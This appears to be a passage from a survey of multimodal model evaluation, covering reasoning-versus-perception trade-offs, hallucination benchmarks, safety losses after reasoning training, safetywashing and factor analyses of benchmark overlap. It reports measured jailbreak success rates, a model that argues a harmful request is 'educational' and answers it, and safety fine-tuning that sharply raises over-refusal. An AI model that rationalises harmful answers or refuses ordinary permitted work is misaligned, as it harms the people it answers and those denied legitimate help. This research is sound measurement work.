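Liu and colleagues built RH-Bench to measure both abilities together. It has 500 reasoning questions, from sources such as MathVista and MMMU, and 500 perception questions, from sources such as MMHal-Bench and HallusionBench. The tester runs a model at several reasoning lengths and records its reasoning accuracy $R$ and perception accuracy $H$ at each. After rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 and sorting the results by $R$, the tester calculates the area under the curve of $H$ against $R$:

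$$\text{RH-AUC}=\sum_{i=0}^{n-2}(R_{i+1}-R_i)\,\frac{H_{i+1}+H_i}{2}.$$

An invented model tested at three lengths shows the calculation:

| Length | Reasoning accuracy | Perception accuracy | $R$, rescaled | $H$, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40% | 60% | 0 | 1 |
| Medium | 48% | 58% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Long | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |

$$0.8\times\frac{1+0.8}{2}+0.2\times\frac{0.8+0}{2}=0.72+0.08=0.80.$$

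If perception had already dropped to 52% at the medium length, the area would be only 0.50. A model therefore scores higher if it keeps its visual accuracy until it has made most of its reasoning gains.

But rescaling can hide the size of a loss. If the minimum and maximum come from each model's own scores, as in this example, a model whose perception falls from 60% to 59.8% and then 59% also gets 0.80. A model whose perception improves from 50% to 58% and then 60% gets 0.50, although it has no trade-off.

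In the published results, for example, ThinkLite-VL-7B beats OpenVLThinker-7B on both perception (63.3% against 59.2%) and reasoning (50.4% against 48.9%) but has a lower RH-AUC (0.52 against 0.54). Readers therefore need both accuracies as well as the RH-AUC.

Liu and colleagues found that larger models generally balance perception and reasoning better. The 7B models score 0.55 on average and the 3B models 0.49. Ocean-R1, the only model listed in both sizes, rises from 0.53 to 0.63, and its perception and reasoning accuracy both improve. But two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, and R1-OneVision-7B scores 0.46, no better than the weakest 3B model. The models also differ in their training data, and the type and subject of that data seemed to matter more than its quantity.

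### FREAK: details that contradict common sense

Prompting a model to reason can also reduce its visual accuracy, even without further training. *FREAK* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on realistic generated pictures with one detail edited to contradict common sense, such as a traffic light with the red lamp at the bottom. Students answered 86.7% of the 1,799 questions correctly, while the best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 45.5% correctly.

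The team compared direct answers with step-by-step answers in 11 models, six of which are in the table. For o3, the comparison is between low and high reasoning effort.

| Model | Direct | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-multimodal | 33.3% | 25.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 39.4% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% | 40.7% |
| o3 | 45.2% | 43.0% |
| GLM-4.5V | 41.6% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.1% | 40.0% |

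Ten of the 11 models lost accuracy, though a few of the losses were small enough to be noise. The seven models that were only prompted to reason lost 4.4 points on average, while the four with a built-in reasoning setting lost 1.2. Training a model to reason may therefore limit the loss of accuracy.

To see where the reasoning went wrong, Yin and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct option after each step in three models. In more than 70% of the cases, the model favoured a wrong option from the start and became more confident in it. In the others, it first favoured the right answer and switched after inventing a detail late in its reasoning. Only these late switches clearly show reasoning turning a correct answer into a wrong one.

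FREAK is also unusually hard for a model that relies on what is normally true. InternVL3-38B answered 93.6% of a subset of questions correctly with the unedited pictures and 44.0% with the edited ones. A drop in FREAK score is stronger evidence of lower accuracy on unusual scenes than on everyday photographs.

Reasoning can also reduce perceptual errors while increasing errors of other kinds. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks answers against controlled reference worlds. In its tests, extended thinking cut Claude Opus 4.6's perceptual errors from 3.7% to 1.7% but raised its errors about cause and effect from 20.1% to 25.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern.

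### Safety after reasoning training

*Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared seven multimodal reasoning models with their base models. On three jailbreak tests, the attack success rate rose in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 11.5 points. The study also used SIUO, a test of 167 image-text pairs in which the image and text are each harmless alone but risky together. The table shows changes in percentage points for four of the models.

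| Reasoning model | FigStep attacks | MM-SafetyBench attacks | JailbreakV attacks | SIUO safety (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | +29.0 | +33.8 | +27.9 | −10.2 |
| R1-Onevision | +5.0 | +13.1 | +19.6 | −12.6 |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | +6.6 | +13.8 | +11.4 | +10.9 |
| MM-Eureka | +0.8 | +0.5 | −3.2 | 0.0 |
| Average of all seven | +8.6 | +15.0 | +11.0 | −2.5 |

Kimi-VL-Thinking became easier to jailbreak but better at detecting hidden risks. Lou and colleagues suggest that long reasoning gives a model more opportunity to detect danger. It can also produce a justification for a harmful answer, such as that the request is educational. On FigStep, which puts harmful requests inside pictures, 29.4% of R1-Onevision's responses contained safe reasoning but an unsafe answer.

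A benchmark's average can hide a large change. In the chat part of MSSBench, which mixes safe and unsafe situations, LlamaV-o1 scored 53.2%, almost the same as its base model's 53.9%. But the model had become much more cautious, so its score rose from 22.1% to 47.0% on unsafe situations and fell from 85.6% to 59.3% on safe ones.

The safety losses may come from the training data rather than from reasoning itself. Reasoning training often uses new data with few safety examples, and ordinary fine-tuning on such data might also weaken a model's refusals. The training method also seems to matter, since the two models trained mainly through reinforcement learning, MM-Eureka and LMM-R1, had the smallest average changes on the jailbreak tests.

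*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) examined the OLMo 3 family of text-only models. On one test, the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of requests. The final reasoning version did so for 7.6%, much less often than the base model but more often than the final version without long reasoning (3.9%). The two final versions had different training data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning either.

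Further training can restore much of the lost safety. Lou and colleagues fine-tuned R1-Onevision on safety examples with written-out reasoning, which reduced the success rate of FigStep attacks from 72.2% to 15.8% and raised the model's SIUO score from 17.3% to 71.3%. However, this training sharply increased over-refusal in the SafeGRPO comparison.

### Training that improved both

Developers can also reward accurate perception during reasoning training. Tian and colleagues' method, VAPO, interrupts each chain of reasoning at 20 random points and asks the model whether a claim about the image is true. The total reward is

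$$R_{\text{answer}}+R_{\text{format}}+0.1\,\mathbf{1}[\text{answer correct}]\,R_{\text{perception}},$$

where $R_{\text{perception}}$ is a weighted share of correct judgements, with later ones counting more. The model gets the perception reward only if its final answer is right, so it cannot profit from cutting its reasoning short.

VAPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on six mathematics and logic tests from 40.1% to 51.1%, and its HallusionBench score from 50.0% to 57.4%. Two of the three other reasoning models in the comparison also beat the base model on HallusionBench, so reasoning models do not always lose visual accuracy, even without VAPO.

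Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing with You*, gave perception its own training signal. One model acts as both an observer, which describes the parts of the image relevant to the question, and a solver, which uses that description to answer. The observer's reward is the solver's success rate, or zero if the description gives away the answer. For the first 40 of 200 training steps, the solver does not get the image, so it has to rely on the description.

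The method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on eight reasoning tests from 42.5% to 49.6%, with gains on all eight. On WeMath, a mathematics test, errors that GPT-5.1 classified as perceptual fell by 39.2%, and reasoning errors fell by 23.8%. Ordinary reinforcement learning also reduced perceptual errors, but only by 7.6%.

This is good evidence that reasoning and perception can improve together on mathematical diagrams. However, none of the eight tests specifically measures hallucination, and the analysis covers only wrong answers. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *MM-THEBench* that a model can misread an image and still reach the right answer by coincidence.

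A joint gain can also depend heavily on the baseline. VAPO reportedly raised the MMStar score from 54.9% to 63.0%, but Miao and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same base model. With that baseline, the eight-point gain would become a loss of about one point. The HallusionBench gain needs a similar check under matched conditions.

Safety and usefulness can also improve together. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended SRPO, the safety method that trains a model on its reasoning steps, by teaching the model to ask a question when a request could have a dangerous meaning, such as whether a user plans to combine two cleaning products. On Qwen2.5-VL, the average safety score rose from SRPO's 76.2 to 82.8, and over-refusal on MOSSBench fell from 38.4% to 19.7%. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) used a model's own guided reasoning as training data and reported less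 over-refusal at a comparable attack success rate.

Reasoning models are not always less safe. Across larger groups of models, *DeepSight* (2026) found an average multimodal safety rate of 56.3% for reasoning models and 53.8% for others. These averages don't compare matched pairs of models, so they don't contradict the losses that Lou and colleagues measured, but they suggest that such losses are avoidable.

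### Average, worst domain or full profile

A model's average benchmark score can rise while its hallucination gets worse. In this invented example, a developer is choosing between two new versions of a model. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Domain | Old model | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: correct answers | 50 | 74 | 56 |
| Vision: answers without hallucination | 80 | 70 | 82 |
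| Safety: safe and useful answers | 60 | 61 | 63 |
| Average | 63.3 | 68.3 | 67.0 |
| Lowest domain score | 50 | 61 | 56 |
| Worst change from old model | – | −10 | +2 |

Version A has the higher average even though its hallucination rate rose from 20% to 30%, because a 24-point gain in reasoning more than offsets that increase. If reasoning and safety had equal weight, Version A's average would fall below the old model's only if hallucination made up more than 56% of the total weight.

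The lowest domain score doesn't reveal the problem either. It rises from 50 to 61 because reasoning was the old model's weakest domain. Comparing scores across domains is also somewhat arbitrary, since a developer can raise the lowest score by choosing an easier test.

The worst change in any domain reveals the loss, but it is sensitive to noise. If no domain had really changed and each measured change had an independent standard error of two points, the worst measured change would still average −1.7 points with three domains and −3.0 with nine. A developer should therefore decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable and check whether the measured loss exceeds the noise.

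In Tian and colleagues' comparison, Vision-R1 averaged 59.9% on four general tests, up from the base model's 55.6%, while its HallusionBench score fell from 50.0% to 49.5%. The half-point fall may be noise, but a reader who saw only the average could not tell that hallucination had not improved.

The full profile is the most useful of the three because readers can apply their own priorities. Version A might suit someone who wants help with geometry, but someone who needs accurate descriptions of photographs should choose Version B. The profile should list hallucination, attack success and over-refusal on separate rows. It can be accompanied by an average, and by the worst change to help readers spot losses that need a closer look.

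## Whether many benchmarks measure only a few abilities

A model's separate benchmark scores are more informative than their average only if the benchmarks measure different things. If models that do well on one benchmark nearly always do well on the others, dozens of scores may contain only two or three separate facts about a model. Researchers check for this by comparing many models' scores across many benchmarks.

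### How much multimodal benchmarks overlap

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, used existing results for more than 100 multimodal models on over 20 benchmarks. They treat two tests as redundant if both rank the models in a similar order. Their main measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1. With five models, swapping one pair of neighbours gives 0.9. The redundancy of test $i$ in a group of $m$ tests is its average correlation with the others:

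$$\rho(X_i)=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\rho(R_i,R_j),$$

where $R_i$ is the ranking of the models on test $i$.

Zhang and colleagues found that the overlap between abilities in MMBench depended on which models they compared. Among the 50 weakest models, most pairs of abilities had correlations above 0.6. Among the 50 strongest, the correlations were clearly lower, and recognising celebrities was only weakly related to the other abilities. They suggest that weak models improve at everything together as their basic skills develop, while strong models differ in more specific ways. The weak models' scores may also be more spread out, which alone would raise the correlations. Either way, overlap measured on a broad mix of models overstates the overlap among the leading models that developers usually compare.

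The same study tested how many questions a benchmark needs. The team drew random subsets from 18 benchmarks, 100 times for each size, and compared the resulting rankings with those from all the questions. For most benchmarks, half the questions gave a correlation above 0.95. This correlation is inflated because the full test includes that half. If a half correlates at 0.95 with the full test, two halves with no questions in common correlate at only about 0.8.

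Predicting the scores themselves took over 90% of the questions, although the threshold was also stricter because the subset had to explain 95% of the variation in scores, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.975. A shorter test can therefore be good enough to rank very different models. MMGist, for example, kept models in nearly the same order with 31% of the original questions. But a shorter test is poor at detecting a half-point gain, since halving the number of questions makes the standard error 41% larger.

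Benchmarks with similar names may not overlap much. On four tests of visual mathematics, the rankings of 37 models agreed only modestly. MathVista agreed least with the others, and 30–40% of its questions were outside traditional mathematics, such as general questions about pictures. Removing the general questions considerably raised its agreement with the other three. A low correlation alone therefore doesn't show whether a benchmark measures a distinct ability or contains irrelevant material.

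### Factor analysis

Factor analysis looks for a few underlying abilities that could explain all the correlations at once. Psychologists developed it for human test-takers. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies it to language models by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test question. The method separates the variation in scores that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each one.

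In the simplest version, with scores rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, the score of model $i$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$z_{ib}=\lambda_b f_i+\varepsilon_{ib}.$$

Here $f_i$ is the model's level on the common factor, $\lambda_b$ is the benchmark's loading (how strongly it depends on that factor), and $\varepsilon_{ib}$ is everything else. The factor explains a share $\lambda_b^2$ of the variation on benchmark $b$, and the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.56. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes the two extremes, where either every benchmark measures a separate ability and all correlations between benchmarks are zero, or one general ability explains everything the benchmarks share.

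The evidence suggests that text benchmarks largely measure one shared ability. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variation in scores, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found more structure in an earlier study of 29 text-only models on 27 tasks, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors fitted better than one. They interpreted these as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, which together explained 82% of the variation. With so few models, the statistical fit was poor. Two tests relevant to safety, one of social bias and one of truthfulness, had the highest loadings on the reasoning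 factor, ahead of the mathematics tests.

Benchmark scores can share a common factor without a single ability inside the models producing it. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes a statistical summary of correlated scores from a cause of the correlations. Scores could also be correlated because models have overlapping training data or because later models tend to be better at everything. The common factor may also weaken as developers specialise. On four text benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024 but 64% after reasoning models arrived, though the later group contained only four models.

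### Separating ability from model size

Model size could be the common cause. Kearns studied this with 19 text-only reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. Subtracting the score predicted from each model's size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but much of it remains unexplained.

A conventional factor analysis of the same data gave one dominant factor, with 72% of the shared variation. Kearns proposed a "structured capabilities model" in which a language model's size influences its abilities, and its abilities influence its scores. In this model, scores also follow an S-shaped curve, because they flatten out near chance and 100%. This analysis instead gave two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a smaller one with 14%.

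The S-shaped curve seems to explain most of this change, rather than the adjustment for size. A version with the curve but without size produced almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. All three factors in the full model also remained correlated with size. The analysis therefore gives more support to the idea that the number of factors depends on the statistical assumptions than to the idea that size had made several abilities look like one.

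Model size matters less when a developer fine-tunes an existing model. MM-RLHF training left LLaVA-OV-7B at 7 billion parameters, so even if larger models do better on every benchmark, that gives no reason to expect this model's scores to rise together.

### The safetywashing test

If a general factor drives most benchmarks, it may drive safety benchmarks too. A developer could then train a larger model and present the resulting gain as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined this practice, known as safetywashing, and proposed a test for benchmarks that allow it:

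1. The researcher collects many models' scores on ordinary ability benchmarks and rescales each benchmark to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of these scores that varies most between models. This sum is each model's capability score.
3. The researcher calculates the rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on a safety benchmark, with higher meaning safer.

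For 26 text-only chat models, the first component captured 70.8% of the variation across 12 ability benchmarks. MT-Bench rates conversational answers, and developers often treat it as a test of alignment with human preferences. Its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with capability, compared with 0.62 for Chatbot Arena's user votes. The ability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so MT-Bench was no more distinct from general ability than the ability benchmarks were.

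Ren and colleagues classify correlations below 0.4 as low, but they do not claim that a low correlation makes a safety benchmark good. A benchmark full of wrong labels would also have a low correlation. A property with a high correlation can still matter, since users benefit when better models make fewer harmful mistakes, but a rise in its score is weak evidence of work on safety in particular. The study also covered image classifiers, but not multimodal language models.

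Later text-only studies found lower correlations for other kinds of safety test. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models acting as agents tend towards dangerous behaviour, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and user ratings of general quality. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared agent-safety benchmarks and found that three of them ranked the same 18 models differently. It also shows that small samples can mislead. Two of the benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18.

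### Results for hallucination and multimodal safety

The multimodal evidence is less direct, because most studies compare hallucination or safety with one other property instead of a broad capability score. *VIGOR* (2026) measures whether a model bases its answer on the right evidence in the image. Across 16 multimodal models, those that scored higher on this measure tended to hallucinate less. Its correlation with the average of three hallucination tests, including POPE and HallusionBench, was 0.70, but with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

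Making a model larger does not reliably reduce hallucination. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, LLaVA-1.6 had an overall hallucination rate of 45.2% with 7 billion parameters (the version built on the Vicuna language model), 45.9% with 13 billion and 47.3% with 34 billion. The largest model made fewer errors about objects than the smallest (36.4% against 39.4%) but did worse on questions about knowledge and instructions. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) also found no general benefit from size in three model families, possibly because larger models describe more.

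Visual skills have a common factor too. In *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave 39 multimodal models 20 visual tests adapted from psychology. The average correlation was 0.70 between tests of the same skill and 0.49 between tests of different skills. After the team subtracted each model's overall average, these fell to 0.23 and −0.06. Subtracting the average forces the correlations among the 20 tests to average about −0.05, so the −0.06 is little more than the subtraction alone would produce. The positive 0.23 is better evidence that some specific skills exist alongside the general one.

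The overall score on these tests correlated at 0.81 with MMMU-Pro but at −0.49 with MathVista. Some of these comparisons include few models, so the negative correlation may not hold when more are tested. Still, a general factor estimated from text benchmarks may predict visual ability poorly. In the study by Haznitrama and colleagues, scores on a picture puzzle correlated at just 0.09 with the average of standard benchmarks.

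For multimodal safety, *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) tested 14 open models on six benchmarks that test whether models can tell if a situation is dangerous, such as photographing trains while standing on the track. It measured how well each model's scores separated unsafe cases from safe ones. The table gives some of the resulting ranks, where 1 is the best of 14.

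| Model | MSSBench chat | MSSBench embodied | VSCBench | ASIMOV | MOSSBench and SIUO | HoliSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 1 | 9 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 11 | 1 | 13 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| SmolVLM2-500M | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 12 | 14 |

The average rank correlation over all pairs of benchmarks is 0.56, but individual pairs range from 0.22 to 0.87. Much of the agreement comes from the weakest models, and the average falls to 0.38 without the two that ranked last overall. This matches the weaker overlap among strong models in MMBench. A good result on one safety benchmark is therefore limited evidence of how a model will do on another.

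Some of the disagreement may come from flaws in the tests. In the chat part of MSSBench, unsafe images tend to be larger than safe ones. A rule that uses only image size gets 82.3% of the labels right, which ties or beats six of the seven commercial models in the comparison. On HoliSafe, the request alone separates safe from unsafe pairs about as well as the image does.

General ability seems to help models detect danger. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the chance that a Qwen3.5 model scores a random unsafe case above a safe one rises from 67% for the smallest version to 81% for the largest. But a more capable model can get better at detecting danger without changing the answers it gives users. When Barrios and Barrios gave ordinary requests, without a safety instruction, to the two best models for the chat test, the models' answers barely differed between safe and unsafe scenes. In the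 train example, both models explained camera settings and neither mentioned the track.

### The effective number of benchmarks

A simple formula translates correlation into a number of independent benchmarks. Suppose $k$ benchmarks have scores with variance $\sigma^2$, and each pair has correlation $r$. The design effect, which also applies to questions about a shared photograph, makes the variance of their average

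$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1+(k-1)r\right].$$

The average of $k_{\text{eff}}$ independent benchmarks would have variance $\sigma^2/k_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

With Burnell and colleagues' 27 tasks and average correlation of 0.56,

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{27}{1+26\times0.56}=\frac{27}{15.56}\approx1.7.$$

Adding more tasks would barely raise $k_{\text{eff}}$, which can never exceed $1/r$, or about 1.8 for these tasks. The 20 visual tests, with an average correlation of about 0.5, have a $k_{\text{eff}}$ of 1.9, and the six multimodal safety benchmarks have a $k_{\text{eff}}$ of 1.6.

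These figures depend on what the researcher wants to count. Krakauer uses another measure, the participation ratio, which reflects how evenly the variation is spread across directions. For $k$ benchmarks whose pairwise correlations all equal $r$, it equals $k/(1+(k-1)r^2)$. The table compares the two measures for 27 benchmarks.

| Correlation | Effective number for an average | Participation ratio |
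|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.5 | 21.4 |
| 0.30 | 3.1 | 8.1 |
| 0.56 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.80 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Both measures imply that 27 strongly correlated benchmarks provide far fewer than 27 separate pieces of information. But 1.7 is not a count of abilities, and it does not apply directly to MM-RLHF's 27 benchmarks, because the correlation comes from text-only models tested on other tasks.

### Scores across models and gains from one method

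More fundamentally, the evidence for a training method should not be divided by such a factor, because the correlation $r$ describes how scores vary together across models, while the certainty of an average gain depends on how the errors in the gains vary together.

Two mathematics benchmarks with no questions in common may have scores that correlate at 0.9 across models, because good models do well on both. If a developer tests one model on them before and after training, the sampling errors from the choice of questions are still independent between the two benchmarks. Conversely, if the same language model grades two unrelated tests and gives higher scores to a certain style, a change in style can raise both scores, even if the tests rank other models very differently.

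Suppose 27 gains average 0.8 points and each has a standard error of one point. If the errors have correlation $r_e$, the standard error of the average is $\sqrt{[1+26r_e]/27}$. With independent errors, this is 0.19 points, so the average gain is about four standard errors. With $r_e=0.1$, it is 0.37 points, so the gain is about two standard errors. Wrongly using 0.56, the correlation between models' scores, would give 0.76 points and make the same gain look like noise. The sign test for the MM-RLHF rows also requires the correlation between changes rather than between models' scores. Developers could estimate that correlation by repeating the training with several seeds.

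Gains from different methods also need not follow the pattern found across models. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) applied six methods for reducing hallucination to three older multimodal models, without retraining them. No method raised the average MMStar score of more than one model, and large gains in one category often came with losses in another. On LLaVA-1.5, AGLA raised the mathematics score by 6.4 points but lowered the science and technology score by 10.4.

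Methods with lower hallucination also tended to produce less informative descriptions. Across the methods applied to LLaVA-NeXT, the share of captions with a hallucinated object correlated at 0.73 with the share of real objects mentioned. Two methods reduced hallucination on CHAIR without losing real objects, so the trade-off is not inevitable. But a developer could not infer a method's effect on general ability from its hallucination score, even if hallucination scores and general ability were closely related across models.

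### What a common factor means for a table of gains

A common factor may mean that many benchmarks draw on the same general ability. If so, real progress should raise scores on nearly all of them. Errors peculiar to one test, such as a few leaked questions or a strange scoring rule, tend to average out across many tests. In the study by Huang, Dai and colleagues, the 20 visual tests had a reliability of 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so their total score dependably measures whatever they share.

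The same factor makes the table less useful as evidence about safety. If a safety benchmark depends mainly on general ability, a higher score on it adds little information beyond the other rows. If it depends mainly on something else, gains in the other rows are weak evidence of safety. A long list of gains in reasoning and chart reading therefore cannot replace direct tests of hallucination, harmful answers and over-refusal.

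Which interpretation fits better depends on the pattern of gains. An improvement in one general ability should raise each benchmark roughly in proportion to how strongly it depends on that ability. In MM-RLHF's results for LLaVA-OV-7B, however, conversation and safety improved a great deal, while most percentage scores outside conversation rose by less than a point. General progress is a poor explanation for the steep fall in multimodal jailbreaks when knowledge scores hardly moved. Over-refusal and familiarity with the test source are therefore more important concerns there than safetywashing.

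The concern is greater when a developer releases a larger model that improves on everything. It helps to compare the model's safety score with the score predicted from its capability. If safety typically rises by 0.6 standard deviations for each standard deviation of capability, and a new model gains 0.5 on capability and 0.4 on safety, general progress would account for 0.3 of the 0.4 gain in safety, leaving 0.1 unexplained. With only about a dozen comparable models, the uncertainty in the prediction could easily be larger than 0.1.
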